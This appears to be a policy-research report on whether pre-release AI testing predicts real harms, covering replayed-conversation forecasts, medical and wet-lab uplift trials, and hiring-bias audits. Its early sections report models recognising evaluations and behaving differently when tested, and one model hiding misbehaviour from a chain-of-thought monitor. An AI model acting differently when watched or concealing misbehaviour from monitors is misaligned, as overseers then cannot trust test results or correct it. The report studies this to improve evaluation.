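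Evaluation awareness can bias test results in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026) distinguishes between a model that recognises a test of its conduct and one that only thinks its surroundings are simulated. A model that recognises the test may behave well because of it, so the results understate the risk. A model that only thinks its surroundings are simulated may do something it would never do to a real system, so the results overstate the risk. A regulator therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every model behaves somewhat worse in real use than in tests.

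#### When the model can act

Realism is harder to achieve for AI agents, which edit files, run programs and send requests to other systems. A developer can't run an untested model on live systems to find out whether it would damage them. Williams and colleagues instead had a second AI model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. Another model was then shown a real record and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first, it chose the wrong one only 11.6% of the time. After the simulator was given the original record, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to networks, the error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

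The simulation was less convincing with a newer model. OpenAI's safety report for that model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to the company's coding agent. GPT-6 Astra showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. So the close match between simulated and real conversations that Williams and colleagues found for GPT-5.2 may not hold for newer models.

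In the same simulation, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The difference remained after OpenAI removed tasks in which either model had shown awareness of being tested. But the monitor relied on the models' chains of thought, and OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely to reveal misbehaviour there, so misbehaviour that the monitor missed could explain some of the difference. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested GPT-6 Astra for deception, saw evaluation awareness in 41% to 51% of its runs. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

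### Use by outsiders and other developers

Regulators and academics have no access to ChatGPT's records, so Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Researchers made WildChat in 2023 and 2024 by offering people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their chats. The average error was a factor of 2.44, up from 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

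An outsider usually can't read a model's full chain of thought either. Without it, the average error for deception and similar misbehaviour was a factor of 3.1 instead of 2.5, although the difference could be chance. These results are good enough for an outsider to question a developer's claim that a misbehaviour is very rare, but not to enforce a numerical limit. WildChat may also work less well for other companies' models, because its users were all talking to ChatGPT. To make a forecast before release, an outsider still needs the developer to provide the model.

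OpenAI has used the method in its release process. One estimate in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), made before release, was that about 0.056% of the model's replies might break the company's rules on harassment. That figure does not account for the filters and other safeguards around the model, so OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower. It called the method "still experimental" and warned that some estimates had significant biases.

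Other developers seem to have taken up only parts of the idea. Reflection, an American company, cites Williams and colleagues in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It compared how often its Beam model mentioned being tested during safety tests with how often it did so in WildChat conversations, which stood in for real use. The rates were similar, except in tests that tried to trick the model into breaking its rules. But Reflection used the conversations to judge how realistic its tests were, not to forecast how often Beam would misbehave. It would also struggle to check such a forecast, because anyone can download Beam and run it on their own computers, where Reflection can't see the conversations.

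### Other companies' products

For outcome-based obligations, the most important limit of OpenAI's ChatGPT forecasts is that they excluded business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise and all traffic through the API, the connection that lets other companies build products on a model. The hiring tool, the symptom checker and the companion chatbot would all normally use the API. They would have their own instructions and users, and perhaps a fine-tuned version of the model, and the study does not show how well a forecast for ChatGPT would apply to them.

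Even within ChatGPT, the forecasts covered only people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and excluded conversations with attached files. The data would therefore not include a conversation in which a recruiter uploads CVs and asks for a ranking. The study of coding agents went beyond ChatGPT, but it used the work of OpenAI's own employees, and OpenAI warns against treating that kind of result as a direct measure of safety for outside customers.

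The forecasts also cover only the model's output. For ChatGPT, the share of bad replies reflects both how often a risky situation comes up and how often the model handles it badly, which are two of the factors in the chain from test to harm. This is considerably more than a benchmark provides, but it doesn't show how many people acted on a bad reply or what happened to them. At 32.1 per 100,000, a billion replies would include 321,000 that encourage emotional reliance. They might have gone to 300,000 people who ignored them or to a few thousand who came to depend on the chatbot, and the harm would be very different in each case.

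Replaying a conversation also leaves out how the user would react to the new model. The new model's reply comes at the end of an exchange with the old model, and no user answers it. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, which suggests that this omission matters little for short-term forecasts of their 20 categories. It could matter a great deal for the companion chatbot. If a new model is more flattering, some people may talk to it for longer and confide in it more, and after a few months their conversations may no longer resemble those in the forecast.

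### Could deployers run the forecasts themselves?

The companies that hold the missing conversations could do the replaying themselves. Suppose the health company already offers its symptom checker and wants to switch to a new model. It could run the complete product, including its instructions, databases and filters, on thousands of its own patients' conversations and have clinicians grade the answers. It could also define a bad answer as one that plays down an urgent symptom, instead of relying on a category that OpenAI chose for ChatGPT.

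The numbers are manageable for a common failure. If the new model answers 2% of urgent conversations badly, replaying 5,000 of them would produce about 100 bad answers, enough to place the true rate between roughly 1.6% and 2.4%. The triage service with a reviewing nurse could go further and mix those 100 answers in with good ones for its nurses to check. It would then have an estimate of how many of the model's own mistakes the nurses catch, before any patient sees the new model. (The nurses might be more alert in an exercise than at the end of a night shift.)

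For some deployers, replaying their own records probably gives the best evidence they could get before a switch, but it has practical limits. A clinic with 300 past conversations can't measure much. Health records and job applications are sensitive, so a company may not be allowed to reuse them for testing. The results would also usually come too late for the developer, because deployers normally get a model only after its release. Early access would help. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5. A developer could ask such partners to replay their own records and report the error rates, though it would learn only what they chose to share.

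A company launching its first product has no conversations to replay. It could use transcripts from a telephone advice line, though people may describe their symptoms differently to a nurse than to a chatbot. Alternatively, it could generate artificial conversations. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tests new versions of its customer-service agents in simulation before customers use them. Nubank could run 100 conversations in under ten minutes, and they revealed faults such as failed calls to the bank's software tools. But the tools that would look up or change customers' data returned made-up responses, so the simulation couldn't show whether a customer's problem had been solved. Nubank uses it to discard weak versions early, and still bases deployment decisions on what happens to real customers.

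## Harms that depend on what users do with an answer

Replaying old conversations can show how often a new model writes a bad reply, but not what people do after reading it. To find that out, researchers have to give the model to people. Two teams published randomised trials of this kind in February 2026. One asked members of the public to use AI models to decide what to do about medical symptoms. The other asked beginners to use them to learn laboratory skills that could help someone make a virus.

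### Medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave each of 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten written scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. Participants imagined they were the patient and chose a level of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They also named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

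The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group, which worked without the chatbot, did significantly better than these users, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, although the paper's abstract describes the users as "no better than the control group".

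A patient with chest pain needs to get to hospital whether or not they can name the condition, so for a duty to prevent injury, the level of care matters more than the diagnosis. The trial's results on level of care were less striking. The models alone chose the right level in 56.3% of cases and their users in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. All the groups tended to underestimate how serious the cases were. The trial therefore doesn't show that people using the chatbots chose the wrong level of care more often than they would have with a search engine.

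Developers could have discovered without volunteers that the models were often wrong about the level of care a patient needed. A developer that had tested its model on this question, as well as on diagnosis, would have seen a score of about 56% before release.

#### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues read a sample of 30 conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

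The models also made mistakes. Two participants described very similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Each model mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of its conversations. But the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and left participants to choose among them.

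Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) uses the trial's data to estimate how much was lost at each stage.

| What the researchers scored | Share that included a relevant condition |
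|---|---|
| The model's answer to a doctor's full description | 95% |
| The model's answer to a single message written by a participant | 83% |
| The model's answers in a conversation with a participant | 64% |
| The participant's own final answer | 34% |

Raman and colleagues conclude that better benchmarks could close about half of this gap, because a benchmark can include patients' own wording and longer conversations. The other half depends on what people do with the answer, which only a study of people can measure. The split is about even in percentage points, but proportionally, the wording and the conversation reduced correct answers by about a third, and participants then lost nearly half of those that remained.

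This last loss doesn't fit neatly into the chain from test to harm, which covers bad answers that people act on. Many of these participants received a good answer and didn't use it. Even if a developer eliminated bad answers, these participants could still be worse informed than if they had visited the health service's website.

### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often measure medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues took 236 such questions about the same conditions and gave them to the three models, which mostly scored above the 60% pass mark for humans. For every combination of model and scenario, the exam score was higher than the share of users who named a relevant condition. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while under 20% of its users named a relevant condition.

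The exam scores also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. An exam question supplies all the relevant facts in medical language and a list of answers to choose from. It doesn't test getting the facts from the patient or getting the patient to take in the answer, the two tasks that went wrong in the trial. Noise may partly explain the weak correlation, though. There were only ten exam questions about bleeds around the brain and six about tinnitus, so a single question could change the score considerably.

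Simulated patients seem more promising because they hold a conversation. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations and told it to use everyday language and not invent symptoms. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. They were also much too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten patients chose the right level of care or none did.

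The simulations only weakly predicted in which scenarios real people would choose the right level of care, and did not predict in which they would name the right conditions. These estimates are very uncertain because there were only ten scenarios per model. They show that one simulator, built from a 2024 model and a short set of instructions, was a poor substitute for people. A simulator that imitated the incomplete messages in the trial might do better, and simulated interviewees did predict how well AI interviewers would perform with real interviewees. But a developer would need a trial with people to find out whether its simulator predicted their behavior well.

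### Beginners in a laboratory

Benchmarks suggested that AI models could be dangerously helpful in biology. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1%, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether that knowledge would help beginners. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use the internet only. Participants received safety training but no instructions for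 the experiments, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus were the core tasks because they model the essential steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the people without AI models (6.6%).

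The secondary results suggested more benefit from the models. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was larger and significant. The group with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

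#### What the null result rules out

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 27% of people with AI models would complete the core set, and 12% of people without. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with a median of 40% for the group with models. A developer might fall back on expert judgement when clean test results can't rule out a catastrophe, but here it was no more reliable than the benchmarks.

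The trial rules out a success rate anywhere near 27% for beginners using those models, but the models may still have doubled a small chance of success. Hong and colleagues got far fewer successes than they had planned for, and calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Raising that chance to 80% would take 300 to 400 people in each group, by a standard formula. The forecasters expected the models to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is still within the trial's margin of error.

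#### Clumsy hands or bad advice

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on skills that people can't learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues also suggest that beginners didn't know what to ask or how to spot a wrong answer. But participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

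Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found a simpler problem when they reviewed the conversations and laboratory notebooks. In the DNA task, 56 people with AI models had requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 assembled the DNA correctly. The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56). It could be lower than 41%, because some of the others might have failed at the bench anyway and the 29 may have been unusually able.

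Choosing the pieces is a computer task, and the models often gave wrong advice about it. A better model could correct that advice even if participants' manual skills did not improve. Two trials with the same null result could therefore have very different implications for the next model, depending on where participants failed.

### The same mistake in opposite directions

| | Medical advice | Laboratory biology |
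|---|---|---|
| Model tested alone | Named a relevant condition in 95% of cases | Outscored virologists on practical questions |
| People with the models | Fewer than 34.5% named one | 5.2% completed the core set |
| People without the models | Significantly more named one | 6.6% completed the core set |
| What the model's score overstated | The benefit | The danger |

In both the medical case and the laboratory trial, the score of a model tested alone overstated what people could do with its help. A regulator that relied on such scores would be too lenient about a symptom checker, where everyone wants users to succeed, and too strict about biology, where regulators fear that users will succeed.

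The error may not always be on the strict side, because a trained biologist with better tools and months to work might get much more from a model than these beginners did. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Would newer models change the results?

Both trials used models that are now old. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and Hong's trial ended in August 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes they found, and that these models handle badly written questions much better than the older ones did. They think a new trial could find more benefit to beginners. After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only 7% of people with models to complete the core set in a 2026 repeat. Nobody appears to have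 published a repeat of either trial with 2026 models.

A more knowledgeable model might not help much with medical advice, because Llama 3 alone already named a relevant condition in 99.2% of cases. To help more, a newer model would have to ask better questions and explain its answer more clearly.

Some evidence suggests that better design can achieve this. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial that Google's health app offered to 5,960 adults in the United States. The trial compared a chatbot given minimal instructions with two versions of an AI agent that led people through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to each patient than the chatbot's, and about as safe. People who used the agents were also more likely to say that they felt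 prepared.

People can feel prepared without getting better care, however. In a study of five hospital doctors, *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) found that the doctors' satisfaction with an answer didn't depend on whether its references were accurate or relevant. OpenAI similarly mistook users' approval of its sycophantic GPT-4o update for a sign that the update was good for them.

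#### Pretend patients and real ones

Another objection is that Bean's participants weren't ill. They earned £2.25 each and risked nothing by skimming the reply. A real patient might read more carefully, and could answer questions about symptoms that the scenario didn't mention. But a frightened person might describe their symptoms less clearly. This objection affects the absolute scores more than the comparison with the control group, because the control group was also pretending to be ill.

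A study with real patients also found a gap between what people thought of AI advice and what it achieved. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck and colleagues (2026) gave health workers at two Nigerian clinics AI feedback on their plans for each patient. The workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and were very satisfied with the advice. But according to Raman and colleagues, the advice didn't make them any better at deciding which patients to test for conditions such as malaria.

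#### When users do benefit

Some trials have found large benefits. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases, and half of the students had help from an AI model. Those with the model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for the others. They may have gained so much more than Bean's participants because medical students know which details matter and can judge whether a suggested diagnosis makes sense.

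AI models can also help beginners with work done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments up to 13 hours to solve difficult biology problems. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. So the benchmarks correctly suggested that models would help beginners, although the models often did better alone than beginners did using them.

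This is weaker support for benchmarks than it seems, because the test problems were taken from the benchmarks. It shows that people can use a model to answer the kind of question the model is good at. Benchmarks are probably most informative about users whose work resembles a benchmark, with all the information written down and a written answer to hand in, and less informative about people who ask a chatbot about chest pain.

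### Testing with people before release

The trials by Bean and Hong show that tests of a model on its own poorly predict what people do with it. This doesn't mean that testing before release can't work, because a developer could run both trials before release with only a finished model and some volunteers.

Developers have already run smaller trials of this kind. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic tested how much its Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models helped beginners plan to acquire biological weapons, and the results contributed to its decision to classify Claude Opus 4 as needing stricter safeguards. But earlier trials often had only eight to ten participants, enough to detect only very large effects.

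#### Cost and speed

Testing medical advice can be cheap. Bean's team paid 1,298 participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, and collected all the data in under eight weeks. The doctors' and researchers' time would have cost much more, but any company with the money to launch a symptom checker can afford a test like this.

Larger trials would be affordable too. Suppose 2% of people with urgent symptoms wrongly decide to stay at home after using a search engine, and a chatbot raises this to 4%. A trial would need about 1,140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Paying them at Bean's rate would cost about £5,100. If the rates were 0.2% and 0.4%, the trial would need about 11,700 per group and cost about £53,000. A company that skipped such a trial would find it harder to argue under the EU's product liability rules that nobody could have discovered the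 problem.

Laboratory trials are much more demanding. Hong's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a personal account by one of the people who ran it, published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The two best-known biology benchmarks cost roughly $0.4 million and $2.9 million, so this team member sees a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money.

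Large trials can also take too long to finish before a release. Developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models came out while Hong's trial was running. The author therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year on several models at once, and using the results to check the benchmarks that developers run on every model in between. This would accept some risk between trials, assuming that a developer could tighten its safeguards if a trial found a problem. The author notes that the proposal doesn't work for releases that can't be reversed, such as a model that anyone can download and keep.

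#### Whether one trial covers another product

Bean's trial gives some reason to think that results can carry over between similar models. The three models came from different companies and had different strengths, but users of all three did worse than the control group at naming conditions and about as well at choosing a level of care. A developer releasing another general chatbot in 2024 should have expected similar results until it had evidence otherwise.

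Applying the results to a different product is riskier. The health company's symptom checker might ask every patient a fixed series of questions, which could prevent many of the incomplete descriptions in Bean's trial. Google's comparison suggests that this kind of guidance can improve a conversation. A developer that tested only a plain chat window would therefore underestimate a well-designed symptom checker, and might overestimate a badly designed one. Results also depend on who the users are, so a trial with medical students would be weak evidence of how well the public would do.

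To help check whether a benchmark result applies to a product's users, Raman and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's designer fill in a card. It would state who wrote the questions, whether they include all the necessary information, whether the model gets one message or a conversation, and whether the test treats the model's answer as the final decision. A developer could publish these facts without knowing who will use its model. A company building a product would then check which of them hold for its users, and run further tests where they don't. When Raman and colleagues filled in a card for Bean's test of the models alone, none of its assumptions fully held for patients using a chatbot.

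The health company could then test its finished symptom checker on volunteers, with its own instructions and filters in place, before any patient uses it. Testing would be harder for the maker of the companion chatbot. An afternoon's trial can't detect dependence that develops over months, and an ethics committee is unlikely to let researchers give a chatbot to suicidal teenagers to see whether it makes them worse.

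## Harms that consist in unequal treatment

A doctor can read one of the symptom checker's answers and judge whether it was dangerous. One rejection from the hiring tool may well be discriminatory, but nobody can tell without seeing how the tool treats other applicants.

Comparing two applicants often isn't enough either. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, had four language models score CVs for jobs in India, changing only the applicant's name. OpenAI's GPT-OSS scored one CV at 55 out of 100 under the name Pooja Nadar, whose surname belongs to a protected caste or tribal group, and at 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy, whose surname doesn't. In other pairs, the name from a protected group scored higher. Across 80 named versions of each CV, Roy and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the surname's group and the score. Someone who tested only a few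 pairs could have reported bias in either direction.

### The impact ratio

The usual way to compare groups is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. The four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, comes from guidelines that US federal agencies issued in 1978. It is only a rule of thumb, and a smaller difference can count against an employer if it is statistically and practically significant.

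The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, plans to rescind the guidelines. It has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. National Law Review reports that the EEOC planned a final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and that other agencies could keep using the guidelines. Rescinding them wouldn't repeal the Civil Rights Act. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the commission, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the act's disparate impact provisions apply to AI screening, and that the central question is whether a tool measures what the job requires.

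The earlier hiring example showed that the same scores can produce different impact ratios at employers with different cut-offs. The table below extends that invented example to two other employers. Group B again scores 0.2 standard deviations lower than group A on average, and the cut-offs are in standard deviations from group A's average.

| | Lenient employer | Selective employer |
|---|---|---|
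| Cut-off | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Share of group A selected | 69% | 6.7% |
| Share of group B selected | 62% | 4.5% |
| Impact ratio | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Largest gap in average scores that meets the four-fifths rule | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Places lost per 1,000 group B applicants, compared with group A's rate | 74 | 22 |

The same model meets the rule in one deployment and fails it in the other, where the gap is nearly twice the limit.

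As the last row shows, the gap leaves group B with fewer lost places at the selective employer, which fails the rule, than at the lenient employer, which passes. A law that limited the number of lost opportunities could therefore have the opposite result from one that limited the ratio.

#### How an audit can miss the problem

New York City requires an annual independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. If a tool produces scores, the city's rules require the auditor to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If the two groups in the example are the same size, the ratio of those shares is 0.85. An employer could publish this reassuring figure and then interview only the top few per cent of applicants, in which case the ratio of the groups' interview rates would be 0.67.

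Changing the model can also change the ratio. Roy and colleagues found that the cut-off score that best matched each model's shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100. An employer that switches models but keeps its cut-off at 60 could unintentionally become much more or less selective. Roy and colleagues therefore assess the whole configured system rather than the model alone, as Srivastava does.

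Even real hiring records can mislead if there are few of them. Suppose a tool has no gap between the groups, and the selective employer gets 100 applicants from each group and selects about seven from each. By chance alone, one group's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about two times in three. With 10,000 applicants from each group, this would almost never happen.

#### When employers share a model

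People usually apply to more than one employer, so a harm can also build up across a labour market. Suppose applicants apply to five companies that all use the lenient cut-off. If each company's tool scored them independently, about 0.3% of group A and 0.8% of group B would be rejected by all five. If the companies used the same model and it gave each applicant the same score every time, those figures would be 31% and 38%. Real tools would fall in between, because different tools would give low scores to many of the same weak CVs.

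*Monocultural Biases* (2026) studied this problem by having language models choose whom to call for an interview. The models' shared biases led to unequal rates of exclusion across the market, from 12.2% for one demographic group to 21.7% for another. No employer could find this pattern in its own records, and a developer couldn't find it by testing only its own model.

### Ten bias tests on ten models

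A developer that can't predict an employer's impact ratio might still hope to show that its model is less biased than its competitors' models. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, checked whether existing tests support such comparisons. They ran ten tests of gender bias about occupations, one of them their own (*BiasLab*, 2026), on ten leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2.

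Two well-known tests, BBQ and BiasAsker, detected almost no bias because the models nearly always answered the tests' direct questions about stereotypes with "unknown" or "equal". Developers have often used BBQ to report on their models' bias, but a good score on it now provides little information.

The other eight tests detected bias by the study's own criterion. In the table, a positive score means the models favoured men or followed stereotypes, and a negative score means they favoured women.

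| Test | What the model had to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describe an imaginary person | +0.57 |
| WinoBias | Work out which worker "he" or "she" refers to | +0.27 |
| OpinionQA | Answer a survey about the workplace | +0.19 |
| Discrim-Eval | Make yes-or-no decisions as names change | 0.00 |
| BOLD | Write freely, with the tone scored | −0.04 |
| Reference Letters | Write a reference | −0.04 |
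| Hiring | Choose between two equal candidates | −0.37 |
| *BiasLab* | Agree or disagree with mirrored statements | −0.38 |

The count of eight comes from a lenient check. Guey and colleagues ignored the direction of each model's score, averaged the sizes, and checked whether the margin of error reached zero. An average of sizes can't be negative, so random noise alone would usually pass. The evidence is convincing for the five tests with large scores, whose direction hardly changed when the researchers resampled the questions, but weak for Discrim-Eval and Reference Letters, where the direction was close to random.

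#### The direction depends on the format

Models mostly followed stereotypes when they wrote freely or interpreted a pronoun, and favoured women when they had to choose between candidates. In a similar test of social class, the models favoured the working-class candidate even more strongly, choosing them over the elite one in 273 of 278 hiring decisions.

This matters for employers because discrimination law also protects men. A developer that saw only the persona results might train its model to favour women more, and so worsen its bias against men in hiring decisions. The forced choice between two equal candidates is also artificial, since a recruiter would normally have more information. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every question in the hiring test, saying it couldn't decide on names alone. That is arguably the right answer, but it left the model without a score.

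#### The rankings don't agree

The eight tests' rankings of the models agreed no better than chance. Guey and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when there is no overall agreement. For the nine models that every test could score, they got 0.07, below the 0.12 that random rankings would average. With so few models, the result rules out strong agreement but not weak agreement.

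A recruitment-software firm could justify buying either GPT-5.2 or Mistral Large by choosing which test to cite. GPT-5.2 was the least biased model on Marked Personas but had the third-largest tilt in the hiring test, while Mistral Large was the most biased on Marked Personas but had no net tilt in the hiring test.

One possible explanation is that leading models have become too similar to rank. Guey and colleagues checked this by adding six older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. They estimated each test's reliability by comparing the rankings from two halves of its questions, where 1 means perfect consistency. Adding the weaker models made some tests more reliable, with Marked Personas rising from 0.39 to 0.71. But the tests still disagreed with each other, even when ranking only the six weaker models (*W* = 0.11). Only two of the six tests in this check rated the weaker group as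 more biased than the leading models.

Guey and colleagues conclude that the tests probably measure different things. The results on direction support that, but the check with weaker models offers only limited support because it left out the hiring test and WinoBias, the two most reliable tests. *BiasLab*'s reliability rose from 0.11 to only 0.22. By a standard formula, two tests with reliabilities of 0.71 and 0.22 would have a correlation of only about 0.4 even if they measured the same thing. Noise could therefore still explain a good part of the disagreement between the tests.

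The noise comes largely from the small number of questions. Each test had between 12 and 40, and Guey and colleagues estimate how many it would take to reach a reliability of 0.8 on models this similar:

| Test | Questions used | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 12 | about 38 |
| Marked Personas | 40 | about 248 |
| *BiasLab* | 32 | about 1,000 |

These estimates are rough, but repeating the tests with a few hundred more questions would cost little and would show how much of the disagreement is real. The repeat should also use the original versions of the tests, because Guey and colleagues rebuilt all ten themselves.

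The ranking result also held for social class (*W* = 0.10). For age, the tests agreed more than chance would predict, but the agreement was no longer significant once the researchers removed tests that barely distinguished between models.

The wording of prompts is another source of disagreement between tests. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2024), in *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?*, compared tests on ten older models and found correlations of only 0.3 for gender bias and 0.18 for religious bias. They then paraphrased the prompts and kept the combinations that agreed best, which raised the correlations to 0.90 and 0.98. Because they selected the prompts for agreement, the higher correlations aren't evidence that the revised tests measure discrimination.

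### Does a model's bias carry over to its applications?

The tests above examine what a model writes. Other tests measure the associations inside a model, and researchers have argued for longer about whether those results predict bias in products built on it. If they do, a developer could reduce the bias once and every customer would benefit.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) ran the first large study of whether bias measured in a model correlates with bias in the applications built on it, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They used word embeddings, an older technology that represents each word as a list of numbers, and measured, for instance, whether male words were closer than female words to words about careers. They then deliberately made the embeddings more or less biased and trained two kinds of application on them, one to work out whom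 a pronoun refers to and one to detect hate speech. In most conditions, bias in the embeddings had no correlation, or a negative one, with bias in the application.

In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) noticed that the intrinsic and extrinsic metrics often measured different stereotypes. For example, one might measure a stereotype about girls and mathematics, and the other a stereotype about women and medicine. When they used both metrics to measure the same stereotype, they found moderate to high correlations for pronouns, but little or none for hate speech.

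Studies of early language models had similar problems. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) trained five models to identify people's occupations from their biographies. Some measures of the models' internal bias correlated strongly with bias in this task, and others much less. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a strong correlation between a model's bias and an application's bias disappeared when the researchers measured the two on different sets of sentences. The model's bias then explained only 2.5% of the variation in the application's bias.

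#### The case for transfer

Two studies from 2025 found that bias does carry over in newer models. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) compared models' basic word predictions with their answers to ordinary prompts, using the same sentences and the same measure of gender bias. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the two bias scores was at least 0.94 in every model. If a model associated nurses with women in its word predictions, it almost always did so in its answers too.

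This is good evidence that prompting doesn't remove stereotypes, but a correlation across occupations measures the pattern of bias, not its size. In Llama 3 70B, a simple prompt reduced the average bias from 22% to 10% while the pattern stayed nearly the same. A developer could therefore predict which occupations would show bias, but not how much. The prompted task was also still a pronoun test, which is very different from what a hiring tool does.

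In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) reduced the bias in three small models. They trained the models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities when answering questions such as who often has trouble repaying a loan. They then tested the models in applications that predict people's credit risk, income and employment. When they fine-tuned the models for these tasks, gender disparities got worse in only 4 of 27 comparisons.

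This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the model's bias themselves. However, the benefits were often small. The treatment cut Llama's gap between "women" and "men" from 0.56 to 0.06, but when the fine-tuned model predicted who earned over $50,000, the gap between the shares of men and women it picked shrank only from 30.8 to 30.3 percentage points. Men earn more in the data, so fine-tuning probably reintroduced much of the gap. On credit risk, the same treatment roughly halved one model's gap and more than doubled another's.

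#### Why the studies disagree

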